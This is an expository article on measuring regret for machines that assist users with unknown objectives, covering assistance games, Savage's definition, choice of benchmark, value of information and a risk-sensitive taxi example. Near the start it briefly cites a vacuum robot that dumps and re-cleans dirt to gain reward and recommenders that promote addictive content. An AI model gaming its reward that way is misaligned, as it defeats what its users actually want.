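# Regret as a measure of how well a machine assists a user whose objective it does not know

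## What regret measures when a machine must guess what its user wants

In the study of machines that assist people, regret is the value a user loses because the machine did worse than a stated benchmark. The usual benchmark is a machine that knew from the start what the user wanted, which real machines rarely do. A self-driving taxi has to pick a route before it knows how much the passenger minds an unpredictable journey. An automated portfolio manager trades before it has learned how much risk the client will accept. Some of their choices will be worse than those of a better-informed machine, and regret measures how much value the passenger or client loses as a result.

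Programming the objective in would avoid the guessing, but people write objectives down badly. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat a textbook case in which a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, similarly criticises recommendation systems, which pursue engagement very effectively and promote polarising or addictive content in the process. If the stated goal is wrong, a more capable optimiser makes the results worse. Both works therefore propose a machine that stays uncertain about the objective and treats the user's behaviour as evidence about it.

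### The assistance game

The standard model of a machine that must guess what its user wants is the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and their co-authors introduced as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Its two players, a human and a machine, both see the current state of the world, s, at each step. The human takes an action h, the machine takes an action m, and the two actions together set the probabilities of the next state. Both players then receive the same reward, R(s, h, m; θ). The parameter θ, called the user's type, fixes what the user wants, and only the human observes it. The machine has a prior, a probability distribution over the possible types, which the human also knows.

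Every version of the game includes the hidden type and the common reward, but other details vary. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), the human moves first in each step and the machine sees the move before it responds. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the pair plays many rounds, with a separate preference in each.

The machine shares the human's reward as its fixed aim and learns over time what that reward consists of. This does not mean that it copies the human's tastes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that watches somebody make coffee every morning should not end up wanting coffee itself.

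The criterion is the quantity by which a user of a given type judges outcomes. In the 2016 paper it is the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards discounted, but some users, such as the taxi passengers below, also care about how widely the outcomes spread. A policy is a rule that says what to do given everything observed so far. Only the human's policy can depend on θ. A joint policy is a pair of policies, one for the human and one for the machine.

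The last term is belief, the machine's current probability distribution over types. It starts out as the prior, and each human action changes it by Bayes' rule:

new probability of θ ∝ old probability of θ × probability that a human of type θ would take this action

The second factor needs a theory of how people of each type behave. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this dependence on the whole human policy a distinctive feature of assistance games. The same action can shift the machine's belief in different directions, depending on what sort of human it assumes it is watching.

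In a small example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human and a robot make office supplies. The human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items in any mix. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Take a human with θ = 0.54, who likes paperclips very slightly better, and a robot whose prior treats every θ as equally likely. Suppose first that the human works as if no robot were there. The human's best move is then to make two paperclips, worth 1.08. The robot expects this behaviour, so it infers only that θ is above one half and makes 90 paperclips. These are worth 48.6 to the human, for a total of 49.68.

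Now suppose the human makes one of each, worth 1 in total, and the robot takes the even split to mean a weak preference. It makes 50 of each, which brings the total to 51. The human has given up 0.08 to teach the robot something worth 1.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best joint policy does not always have the human act as an expert would in isolation. This makes the machine harder to score, because a disappointing total can result from the human's choices or the robot's.

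In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a decision maker acts step by step, the next state depends only on the current state and action, and observations give only partial information about the state. The machine's problem is a POMDP because the hidden type θ is a part of the state that never changes and that the machine never sees. The human's actions serve as the machine's observations.

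Introducing a coordinator who knows only what both players know makes the correspondence exact. At each step, the coordinator gives the machine an action and the human a decision rule, which lists the action to take for each possible human type. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the resulting POMDP. The hidden state consists of the world state and θ, each action combines a decision rule with a machine action, and the observation is the human's last action.

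From this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive that some optimal joint policy depends only on the current state and the machine's belief, so the machine doesn't need to keep the rest of the history. Computing such a policy is still demanding because the number of decision rules is the number of human actions raised to the power of the number of types. The human in the office-supply game has three possible actions, so with ten possible values of θ there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules at a single step. Later work found much faster methods, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still describe planning over beliefs as intractable for a robot that has to compute its strategy while it runs. Anyone who measures a machine against the best possible assistant may therefore have to approximate that assistant.

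### Regret for a single decision

The measure itself comes from statistics. In 1950 Abraham Wald published a theory that treated statistical problems as two-person games, and in 1951 Leonard Savage reviewed it. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, traces the concept of regret to that review. The definition appears in full in Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, a book whose first edition dates from 1954. Write I(f; i) for the income that an act f brings when the true state of the world is i. The regret of f in state i is then

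L(f; i) = max I(f′; i) − I(f; i),

where the maximum runs over every available act f′. It is the gap between what the person could have had, acting with certain knowledge of i, and what f in fact brings. The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly when no available act does better than f in that state. Where outcomes are costs the subtraction runs the other way, cost achieved minus lowest cost available. To apply the definition to an assistant, put the user's type in place of the state and the machine's policy in place of the act, and judge both terms by the true type's criterion.

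Savage claimed little originality for this. Wald had used the negative of income, but in the problems he treated as typical, the best act in every state has an income of zero, so the two quantities are equal. Wald, however, regarded the version with the subtraction as Savage's invention.

The subtraction matters because a raw score reflects the circumstances of a decision as well as its quality. This can badly mislead, as one of Savage's examples shows. A person faces three coins, either two pennies and a dime or two dimes and a penny, and must guess whether the odd one is a penny or a dime. The person pays a tax of 10 if it is a penny and receives a bonus of 20 if it is a dime. A wrong guess costs another 8 in either case.

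Somebody who correctly guesses "penny" finishes at −10, and somebody who wrongly guesses "penny" when the odd coin is a dime finishes at +12. The mistake earns 22 more than the right answer, but its regret is 8, while the right answer's regret is 0. Regret rightly excludes the tax and the bonus, since no guess could have changed them.

Difficulty can also come from noise. Orabona describes a game in which a player guesses a number between 0 and 1 in each round and receives a penalty equal to the squared error. If the numbers are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, even a player who knew the distribution could do no better than guess its mean, and the average penalty per round would equal the variance. An average penalty of 0.05 is therefore the best possible when the variance is 0.05, but rather poor when the variance is 0.001. Subtracting the variance from the average penalty makes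 results in the two games comparable.

Some users also want things that are hard to provide. And because an assistant chooses from uncertain evidence, it may serve the same user well on one occasion and badly on another. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) describes a similar problem in medicine, where a rule picks a treatment from the results of a random sample. When one of two treatments is better, the rule's regret is the probability that it picks the worse one, multiplied by the welfare lost when it does. Frequent small errors can therefore produce the same regret as rare serious ones.

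The name seems to have come from the mathematician John Milnor, also in 1951. Savage preferred "loss" and found "regret" to be "charged with emotion". Savage also worried that the word would lead people to suppose that the decision maker always finds out what the loss was. The name stuck, and it now has at least three other uses that have nothing to do with scoring an assistant:

- Regret the emotion is what a person feels on learning that another choice would have turned out better, and some economists model people who choose so as to avoid feeling it.
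- In the preference model of Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, a person who compares two stretches of behaviour tends to prefer the one that departs less from optimal decision-making, so that regret explains the person's answers and does not grade the machine.
- Counterfactual regret minimisation is a family of algorithms for solving games such as poker, in which a program plays against itself many times and shifts towards the actions that would have done better at each decision point.

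### Two routes and two passengers

The numbers for the taxi example come from an illustration in *Risk-Sensitive Cooperative Games for Human-Machine Systems* (Capponi, Ghanadan and Stern, 2017), in which a car can take either of two routes. Route A has a mean cost of 30 and a variance of 400, while route B has a mean cost of 35 and a variance of 100. The cost might be minutes, tolls or a mixture of the two. Route A's cost typically falls within 20 of its mean and route B's within 10 (one standard deviation), so A has a lower average cost but is much less predictable.

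The passenger's type θ is a degree of risk aversion, and the criterion, which the passenger wants as low as possible, is

mean cost + θ × variance of cost.

The passenger is either bold, with θ = 0.01, or cautious, with θ = 0.05. For the bold passenger, route A comes to 30 + 0.01 × 400 = 34 and route B to 35 + 0.01 × 100 = 36. For the cautious passenger, route A comes to 30 + 0.05 × 400 = 50 and route B to 35 + 0.05 × 100 = 40. The regret of a choice is the amount by which its total exceeds that of the passenger's best route, which a car that knew θ would take.

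| Route | Cost to bold passenger (θ = 0.01) | Cost to cautious passenger (θ = 0.05) | Regret, bold | Regret, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (mean 30, variance 400) | 34 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| B (mean 35, variance 100) | 36 | 40 | 2 | 0 |

The car made a mistake by taking route B with the bold passenger, but route B was the best it could do for the cautious one. Raw cost makes it look as if the car served the bold passenger better, because the route's cost is 36 for the bold passenger and 40 for the cautious one, who is harder to please on these roads.

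Sending the cautious passenger down A causes five times as much regret as sending the bold one down B, but a count of wrong routes would treat the two mistakes alike. If we judge each trip separately, a car that takes the cautious passenger down A on one trip in five has an average regret of 2 per trip, the same as a car that takes the bold passenger down B every time.

The regret of 10 reflects route A's unpredictability, not a ten-minute delay. Route A's average cost is 5 lower, even for the cautious passenger, but its extra variance of 300 adds a penalty of 0.05 × 300 = 15, which leaves a regret of 15 − 5 = 10. This figure does not depend on how a particular trip turns out. On a lucky day the cautious passenger may cross town on route A for a cost of 20, but the regret of having chosen A is still 10, because the criterion applies to the whole spread of possible costs that the car accepted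 when it chose.

The two routes are equally good when 30 + 400θ = 35 + 100θ, which gives θ = 1/60, or about 0.017. A is better below that value and B is better above it. Regret depends on the route the car chooses, not on the accuracy of its estimate, so a car can be quite wrong about its passenger and still have zero regret. For example, if it estimates the cautious passenger's θ at 0.02, less than half the true figure, it still correctly picks B. Regret is also small when the passenger's true θ is close to the dividing line. For a passenger with θ = 0.018, choosing A instead of B gives a regret of only 0.4.

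The car cannot calculate its own regret at the time because it does not know θ. Savage's worry about the word "regret" fully applies here. An evaluator who knows the passenger's type, perhaps because the passenger is simulated, can calculate the regret. Neither row of the table has a zero for both passengers, so a car that must commit to one route with no clue about who is on board will incur regret with one of them, however well it reasons.

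## Choosing the policy to compare against

A taxi that has to guess what its passenger wants will always have some regret compared with a taxi that knows, but it may have none compared with the best taxi that also has to guess. An evaluator therefore needs to choose the benchmark first, and a regret figure means very little to a reader who doesn't know which benchmark the evaluator used.

Let V(H, M; θ) be the value that a user of type θ receives, by that user's own criterion, when the user follows policy H and the machine follows policy M. E is the average over types, weighted by the prior. The formulas are for rewards. For costs, each maximum becomes a minimum.

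### Five comparisons

An omniscient assistant knows the type but has to work with the human as the human is. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, compare against it when the user has a hidden goal, such as a dish to cook or a folder to find. They take the user's policy as given and do not assume that it is a good one. For an assistant that knows the goal, the user's next move is just another part of how the world responds to the assistant's action, so an ordinary planning method can find the best M. The benchmark is

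E[ max over M of V(H, M; θ) ],

with a separate M for each θ. A regret of zero means that the machine served every type of user as well as if it had known the goal all along, given how that user behaves.

In a simpler setting from the same work, this benchmark requires no computation. Before each of the user's moves, the assistant offers to make the move easier, for example by opening a door. The user gains 1 for every offer that fits and loses nothing for a wrong one. An assistant that knew the goal would get every offer right, so a machine's regret is the number of offers the user turns down.

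In a fully informed pair, both players know θ and plan together. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe the two as a "hive mind", a single decision maker that controls both sets of actions. The value is

E[ max over H and M of V(H, M; θ) ].

Capponi and colleagues use this benchmark for their taxi by letting the passenger tell the car the true θ in the first period. (Their formula contains a maximum, but its quantities are costs, so the smallest value is the best.) Under this benchmark, regret is zero only if the human also plays perfectly, so the human's mistakes increase it.

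The office-supply game gives a different regret under each of these two benchmarks. The human with θ = 0.54 made one of each item to teach the robot, and the pair finished with 51. If the robot had known θ and the human had still made one of each, the total would also have been 51, so regret against the omniscient assistant is zero. If both players had known θ, the human would not have needed to teach the robot. The human would have made two paperclips and the robot 50 of each, for a total of 51.08. Regret against the fully informed pair is therefore 0.08, the amount the human gave up to teach the robot.

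A same-information machine sees only what the tested machine sees. Its value is

max over M of E[ V(H, M; θ) ].

The maximum is now taken outside the average over θ, because a machine that cannot see θ has to use one policy for everybody. Zero regret means that no other use of the evidence would have given a higher average. When the office robot can infer only that θ is above one half, a paperclip is worth 0.75 on average, so making 90 paperclips has an expected value of 67.5, against 50 for the even mix. Making 90 paperclips therefore has zero regret against this benchmark, even though a human with θ = 0.54 gets 1.40 less than an omniscient assistant would have provided. If the human plans too, the maximum is taken over both H and M, which gives the value of the best joint policy in the assistance game.

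The best fixed pair in hindsight belongs to repeated play. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* defines assistance regret against it. Take the preferences that actually came up over all the rounds, and find the one pair of rules that would have earned the most in total:

max over H and M of the sum of V(H, M; θ) over the rounds.

H is a rule that maps preferences to human actions, and M is a rule that maps human actions to machine actions. The benchmark uses hindsight only to choose these rules, and its assistant still sees only the human's action. A regret of zero means that no fixed pair of rules would have earned more over those rounds.

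The last comparison is with the human working alone, whose value is E[ V(H, do nothing; θ) ]. Subtracting this from the value achieved with the machine measures help, not regret. A zero here is a bad result, because the user would have done as well on average without the machine. Help and regret can both be large. If a user earns 10 alone, 60 with the machine and 100 with an omniscient one, the machine has helped by 50 and has a regret of 40.

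### Which benchmarks are higher

With the human's policy H the same throughout, and on average over the prior, four of the five line up:

human alone ≤ same-information machine ≤ omniscient assistant ≤ fully informed pair

At each step the planner keeps its existing options and gains new ones, so the maximum it can achieve cannot fall. The same-information machine could still do nothing, the omniscient assistant could still ignore what it knows, and the fully informed pair could still leave the human's behaviour unchanged.

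The first inequality needs the most care. It requires that the machine can choose to do nothing at any step, an option Fern and colleagues typically give their assistant, and that the human acts the same way with the machine as without it. A human who stops paying attention once the machine starts helping may do better alone than with any machine. The chain also requires exact maximisation. If an evaluator uses a mediocre planner to approximate the best same-information machine, the tested machine may outperform that approximation.

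If the human also plans, the same-information pair may do better or worse than the omniscient assistant. Knowing the objective barely helps a machine whose user ignores every offer of help, so a pair with a good code for communicating may do better even though its machine doesn't know the objective.

The best fixed pair in hindsight never gets more reward than the fully informed pair, which can choose differently in each round. On average, the best fixed pair in hindsight gets at least as much reward as any fixed pair chosen before play starts. But a pair that adapts from round to round can get more, in which case assistance regret is negative.

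### The part of regret that no machine can avoid

Regret against the informed benchmark splits in two:

informed − achieved = (informed − same-information) + (same-information − achieved)

The first bracket is the unavoidable regret, which comes from the machine not knowing the user's type. The second is the avoidable regret, which comes from the machine making poor use of what it does know. Neither can be negative when averaged over the prior.

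Suppose bold and cautious passengers are equally common, and the car has to commit to a route without any evidence of which kind is on board.

| Car | Cost to bold passenger | Cost to cautious passenger | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the passenger | 34 | 40 | 37 |
| Always takes B (best without knowing) | 36 | 40 | 38 |
| Always takes A | 34 | 50 | 42 |

A car that always takes A has an average regret of 42 − 37 = 5, of which 1 is unavoidable and 4 is avoidable. A car might always take A because it was built to ignore risk, like the "machine-neutral" strategy that Capponi and colleagues test, which plans as if θ were zero. With a bold passenger, this car beats the same-information benchmark by 2, so its regret for that passenger is −2. Regret against this benchmark should therefore be read only as an average over users.

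The split between avoidable and unavoidable regret depends on the fraction q of passengers who are bold. Route B has an average regret of 2q and route A has 10(1 − q), and the unavoidable part is the smaller of the two. It peaks at about 1.67 when five in six passengers are bold, which makes the two routes equally good guesses. When nine in ten are bold, A is the better guess and the unavoidable part is back to 1. The car that ignores risk then has no avoidable regret, although it reasons as badly as before. Zero avoidable regret means that the machine's choices were right for this population of users, not that it would choose well for another.

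Not knowing the user's type doesn't always cause a loss. According to *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026), the unavoidable part of the regret is zero exactly when a single action is optimal in practically every state consistent with the evidence. For instance, passengers with θ above 1/60 all want route B, so a car that served only them would lose nothing by not telling them apart. Loss arises when the possible types want different actions and the wrong action leaves them noticeably worse off.

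The same split appears in training. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) train agents on many levels, such as mazes in which a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. If the agent sees the whole level, one policy can act optimally in every level, so average regret equals the shortfall from that policy and none of it is unavoidable. If the agent sees only part of the level, the paper's guarantee has to allow for the smallest expected regret that any fixed policy can reach.

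Whether regret is unavoidable also depends on the evidence the machine has. A passenger who can override the car gives it evidence about what they want, which improves the same-information benchmark and shrinks the first bracket.

### What it is worth to be told

For a single decision, the unavoidable part has an older name, the expected value of perfect information. This is the most that a decision maker should expect to gain from learning the hidden fact before acting. Write a for the act and V(a; θ) for its value. Then

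E[ max over a′ of V(a′; θ) ] − max over a of E[ V(a; θ) ] = min over a of E[ max over a′ of V(a′; θ) − V(a; θ) ].

The left side is the average value with the information minus the best average value without it. Its first term doesn't depend on a, and subtracting a maximum is the same as taking the minimum of the difference, which gives the right side, the smallest expected regret any act can have. Linköping University's lecture on decision theory, *The value of information*, gives a shorter argument. Perfect information would bring the loss to zero, so its average value equals the average loss of the best action available without it.

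According to the lecture, the value of learning the passenger's type also depends on the action the car would otherwise take. It is worth 5 to the car that would have taken A but only 1 to the car that would have taken B. The first car could have gained 4 of its 5 without asking, by taking the variance into account.

*On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* credits the definition of the value of information in risk-neutral settings to Schlaifer in 1959. It gives two definitions for risk-sensitive settings: the increase in expected utility (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) and the most that one should pay for the information (Howard, 1967). We don't need to choose between them under the taxi's criterion, because a fixed fee adds to the mean cost and leaves the variance unchanged. A car that serves both types equally often should therefore pay up to 1 for the answer.

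In a 1967 article reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984), Ronald Howard imagined buying information from a clairvoyant. In his example, a company bids for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. The company's own cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2. Without the clairvoyant, the best bid is 5/4, with an expected profit of 27/96. If the company learns its own cost before bidding, the expected profit rises to 28/96. It rises to 54/96 if the company learns the lowest rival bid instead, and to 56/96 if it learns both.

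The value of an "informed" benchmark can therefore be just above the best that anyone could achieve, or twice that, depending on what information it is given. For an assistant, the natural choice is to give the benchmark the user's type and nothing else. A taxi that was also given today's traffic on both routes in advance would be much harder to match, and regret against it would combine losses from bad luck with losses from not knowing the passenger's type.

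In a longer interaction, the machine learns about the type as it goes, so the gap between the benchmarks is the value of knowing at the start what the machine would otherwise learn late or not at all.

### Three drinks and two buttons

Suppose a user wants tea, coffee or water, each equally often, and can press one of two buttons. The machine sees which button the user presses and brings a drink. The right drink earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.

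A machine that knew the preference would earn 1 per round. A fixed rule from two buttons to drinks can produce at most two different drinks, so at least one preference is never met, and the best fixed pair earns 2/3 per round on average. For example, the left button might mean tea and the right one coffee, so a user who wants water presses either and gets the wrong drink. Over 300 rounds with 100 of each preference, this pair earns 200. Its assistance regret is zero, but it earns a third less than the informed benchmark.

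A second pair is much worse. The user presses the left button regardless of what they prefer, and the machine always brings tea, which is right one time in three.

| Comparison (values per round) | Pair with a code for two drinks, earns 2/3 | Pair that uses one button, earns 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Regret against omniscient assistant or fully informed pair | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Regret against best fixed pair in hindsight | 0 | 1/3 |
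| Regret against best machine given this user's presses | 0 | 0 |
| Help, compared with no machine | 2/3 | 1/3 |

No single row would be enough to repair the second pair. The machine already responds as well as possible to a user who always presses left, so retraining the machine alone would not help. The pair misses a third of the reward because the user and the machine share no code, and another third because the panel has no third button.

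The hindsight benchmark depends on which preferences came up, but not on their order. If the user wanted tea six times in ten rounds, coffee three times and water once, the best fixed pair would earn 9 out of 10. If the user wants tea, coffee and water in strict rotation, a machine that detects the pattern can ignore the buttons and earn nearly 1 per round, while the best fixed pair earns 2/3. Assistance regret is then close to −1/3 per round.

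### Is it fair to use a benchmark that no machine can reach?

The choice of benchmark doesn't affect a comparison between two machines that serve the same users, because the benchmark cancels out. Route A is worse than route B by 4 on average whether the benchmark is 37 or 38. The choice matters when someone wants to know how much room for improvement is left, compares regret across different tasks, or uses regret to guide training.

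The best argument for the informed benchmark is that evaluators can often compute it, because finding the best policy is an ordinary planning problem once the user's type is known. Fern and colleagues prove that finding the best assistant when the type is hidden is PSPACE-complete, even in a world whose own dynamics are deterministic. That puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, so the fair benchmark, the best assistant that doesn't know the type, often can't be calculated.

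Regret against the informed benchmark is an upper limit on avoidable regret, because that benchmark is at least as high as the same-information one. *Sequential Stochastic Optimization in Separable Learning Environments* (2021) uses this to certify policies for problems with a hidden state. It computes the optimal cost for a decision maker who can see the state. If a policy's cost is close to that, the policy is good, and there is no need to find the true optimum.

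The informed benchmark also does not change when designers change what the machine can observe. Suppose they add a third button to the drinks panel and the pair keeps behaving the same way, earning 2/3. Its regret against the best fixed pair rises from 0 to 1/3, although the user is served as well as before. Its regret against the informed benchmark stays at 1/3, and would fall to zero if the pair learned to use the new button.

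Fern and colleagues call it "unlikely" that a real assistant will match one that knows the goal, and they construct a case in which every assistant must fall short. A small gap between a policy and the assistant that knows the goal proves that the policy is good, but a large gap may mean either that the policy is bad or that the goal is hard to guess. Balseiro and Brown (2019), in *Approximations to stochastic dynamic programs via information relaxation duality*, point out that perfect information is quite valuable in many problems, and in those problems the bound it gives on performance is loose.

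A loose bound causes problems in training methods that let an adversary pick the tasks on which the learner's regret is highest. In the maze of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, such an adversary can help by repeatedly moving the cheese out of the corner until the mouse learns to go to the cheese. But *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) shows that regret can stay high on tasks where the learner is already doing the best it can, given what it sees. The adversary then keeps choosing those tasks, and learning stalls. For example, it would always choose the two-button panel, where a regret of 1/3 can never fall, over a task with a regret of 0.2 that practice would remove.

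The objection is decisive against training of that kind. In evaluation, it is a reason to estimate how much of the gap is unavoidable, which is sometimes possible without solving the hidden-type problem.

### Charging for foresight

Operations researchers had the same difficulty with problems such as storing natural gas while prices move. They could simulate workable rules but could not tell whether the rules were good enough. *Information relaxations and duality in stochastic dynamic programs* (Brown, Smith and Sun, 2010) gave a general method for bounding the best possible performance. The method uses an imaginary decision maker who sees more than a real one could and is penalized for using the extra information.

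The only requirement on the charge is that it average zero or less for any policy that uses only legitimate information. When the objective is a cost, adding the charge therefore doesn't raise the average cost of a legitimate policy. The imaginary decision maker could copy any such policy, so the lowest average total (cost plus charge) achievable with foresight is no higher than the best legitimate policy's average cost without the charge. That total is therefore a lower bound on the best legitimate policy's cost. If the charge is always zero, the bound is the informed benchmark.

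*Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (Brown and Smith, 2022), a tutorial on the method, explains how to construct a penalty that is always valid. The penalty is an estimate of an action's value given the hidden facts, minus the average of that estimate given only the information the policy is allowed to use. This difference measures how much foresight inflates the action's estimated value, and it averages to zero for any policy without foresight.

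In the taxi example, route A costs 42 on average and route B costs 38. The charge for each route and passenger is the route's average cost minus its cost to that passenger.

| Passenger | Route | Cost | Charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | A | 34 | +8 | 42 |
| Bold | B | 36 | +2 | 38 |
| Cautious | A | 50 | −8 | 42 |
| Cautious | B | 40 | −2 | 38 |

A car that knows its passenger still picks the route with the lowest total, which is now route B for either passenger. The bound rises from 37 to 38, the cost of the best uninformed car, so no unavoidable regret remains. Brown and Smith prove that every such problem has an ideal charge like this one, which gives the true optimum in every scenario.

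The ideal charge requires the optimal policy's value function, and anyone who had that would not need a bound. But a rough charge can do nearly as well. With a quarter of the charges in the table, the car would take A with the bold passenger for a total of 36 and B with the cautious one for 39.5, and the bound would be 37.75. With half of the charges, the bound would already be 38, and an evaluator testing a car that always takes B would know that its whole regret of 1 was unavoidable. In practice, researchers use an approximate value function, which only has to get the differences between outcomes about right.

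The amount of foresight can also vary, and revealing more never tightens the bound if the penalty for using it stays the same. Brown and Smith give the example of a retailer deciding which products to display, who could be imagined to know every future sale or only the distribution of sales. Knowing only the distribution corresponds to an assistant that knows the user's type but not how each day will turn out.

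Assistance is more complicated because the user's next move depends on what the machine does. Brown and Smith handle such cases by drawing in advance the random numbers that determine each response, so that the randomness no longer depends on the actions. They warn that different ways of doing this may give different bounds.

The imaginary decision maker's choices can also show where a real policy goes wrong. In an inventory problem from the 2010 paper, demand depended on a market state that nobody could observe. The short-sighted rule being tested ordered too much stock, while the policy with foresight cut its orders just before demand fell. No real manager could copy that timing, but the comparison led Brown and colleagues to a better rule that allowed for the chance that demand would drop.

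## Building the measure in a dynamic game

Calculating regret requires specifying the game that the user and the machine play. Capponi and colleagues did this for users who differ in how much they dislike risk, with self-driving taxis and automated financial advice as applications. As in any assistance game, the user and the machine share an aim that only the user knows, but here they may respond to risk differently.

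### Two players and two measures of risk

Their game keeps the states s, actions h and m, transition probabilities, types θ and prior of an assistance game. It replaces the reward with a cost C(s, h, m) in each period and adds two risk measures, one for the human and one for the machine. A risk measure reduces an uncertain quantity to a single number. The human's measure, ρ, depends on the type and applies to costs:

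J(H, M; θ) = ρ_θ(total cost when the human follows H and the machine follows M).

For the taxi passengers, ρ_θ is the mean cost plus θ times the variance, but there are many other choices. For example, *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind* (Smith and Zhang, 2025) studies an agent that has to adapt to a partner whose attitude to risk it doesn't know. The paper models that attitude with cumulative prospect theory, a psychological account of how people misjudge risky options.

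The machine doesn't know θ, so from its side J is uncertain as well. Its own measure, φ, therefore applies over types, weighted by its current belief b:

machine's objective = φ_b( J(H, M; θ) ).

ρ deals with uncertainty about the road, and φ with uncertainty about the passenger's type. Suppose nine passengers in ten are bold. Route A comes to 34 for a bold passenger and 50 for the others, an average of 35.6. Route B comes to 36 and 40, an average of 36.4. If φ is a plain average, the car takes A because its average is lower. If φ is instead the average plus 0.1 times the variance over types, the car takes B. The variance is about 23 for A and 1.4 for B, so A scores 37.9 and B scores 36.5.

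The second car is designed to accept a slightly worse average so that it rarely serves any passenger very badly, and by that standard it is not making a mistake. But an evaluator who averages regret over passengers will find that it has 0.8 more regret than the first car, and will attribute the difference to poor use of information. Average regret is a fair score only for a machine designed to optimize the average.

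When ρ and φ are both plain averages, the model reduces to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, with costs as negative rewards. The cost function must then depend on the type. If the type entered only through ρ, every passenger would judge a route by its average cost and prefer route A.

### Beliefs and equilibrium

The machine updates its belief by Bayes' rule after each human action, as before. If H assigns each type a single action, the update rules out every type that would have acted differently. Observing the costs doesn't help the machine learn θ when θ enters only through ρ. For example, a car could not infer from the lengths of a hundred journeys whether the passenger minded the variation.

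A pair of policies is an equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing policy alone:

1. For every type θ, H minimises J(H, M; θ), given M.
2. M minimises φ_b( J(H, M; θ) ), given H and the beliefs that H leads to.

The first and second conditions must be solved together because each depends on the other. The machine's choice depends on its belief, its belief depends on what each type would do under H, and the human chooses H with the machine's reaction in mind.

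Suppose that bold and cautious passengers are equally common. The car proposes a route, and the passenger can override it for a penalty of 1, which might represent the effort of checking the map. In one equilibrium, the car proposes B and only a bold passenger overrides. The bold passenger's total is then 34 + 1 = 35 instead of 36, and the cautious passenger accepts B at 40, so the average is 37.5. Proposing A wouldn't improve the average, because the cautious passenger would then override and it would still be 37.5.

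### One coordinator in place of two players

The coordinator used to turn an assistance game into a POMDP comes from control theory. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, studied teams whose members each know something the others don't. In their smallest example, two controllers both see one shared bit (a 0 or a 1), each also sees a private bit, and each chooses a bit. A controller's strategy assigns a choice to each of the four combinations of bits it can see, so each controller has 2⁴ = 16 strategies and there are 256 pairs to compare.

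A coordinator who sees only the shared bit can instead give each controller a prescription, which is a rule for choosing based on its private bit. Each controller has four possible prescriptions, so there are 16 pairs, and the coordinator finds the best pair separately for each value of the shared bit. This takes 32 evaluations, and the resulting strategies are as good as the best of the 256 possible strategy pairs.

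Capponi and colleagues apply this method to their game, where a prescription lists the human's action for each type. In their first theorem, they prove that the coordinator's solution is an equilibrium between the two players.

For a single taxi ride, the coordinator has eight plans, one for each combination of the two routes to propose and the four possible sets of passengers who override. The table lists them for an override cost of 1.

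| Car proposes | Who overrides | Cost to bold | Cost to cautious | Average | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | nobody | 34 | 50 | 42 | 50 |
| A | cautious | 34 | 41 | 37.5 | 41 |
| A | bold | 37 | 50 | 43.5 | 50 |
| A | both | 37 | 41 | 39 | 41 |
| B | nobody | 36 | 40 | 38 | 40 |
| B | bold | 35 | 40 | 37.5 | 40 |
| B | cautious | 36 | 51 | 43.5 | 51 |
| B | both | 35 | 51 | 43 | 51 |

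Two plans tie for the lowest average. In both, every passenger ends up on the right route, but one type incurs a loss along the way.

The coordinator is a device for calculation, and real passengers don't take prescriptions from it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that programming both players to follow a set policy is clearly infeasible in their own version, though they think the solution might help train people to be better teachers.

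### The best case and three strategies

Capponi and colleagues measure regret against the fully informed pair, in which the human states θ in the first period. With costs, regret is

E[ J(H, M; θ) ] − E[ min over H′ and M′ of J(H′, M′; θ) ].

In the taxi example with equal numbers of bold and cautious passengers, the second term is again 37. The passenger's statement must carry no penalty and arrive before the car picks a route, or the benchmark would itself include some regret.

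They score three strategies against it. The first machine ignores risk, so it always takes A and has the regret of 5 calculated earlier.

The second serves the average type and doesn't interact. The average of 0.01 and 0.05 is 0.03, and a passenger with that θ would want B, so the car takes B and has a regret of 1. This is the best that a car can do here without interacting. The criterion is linear in θ, so a route's average cost over all passengers equals its cost to the average passenger. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a similar result for a robot that has finished learning and now acts alone, which should maximise reward for the mean θ under its belief. Serving the average type fails when φ is not a plain average. When nine in ten passengers are bold, the average θ is 0.014 and a passenger with that θ would want A, but the car that penalised variation between passengers rejected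 A.

The third machine lets the human override it, with a penalty for each override. When the penalty is 1, the average is 37.5, as the table shows, and the regret is 0.5. All of this regret comes from communication and none from wrong routes, because half of the passengers incur the penalty of 1 to correct the car.

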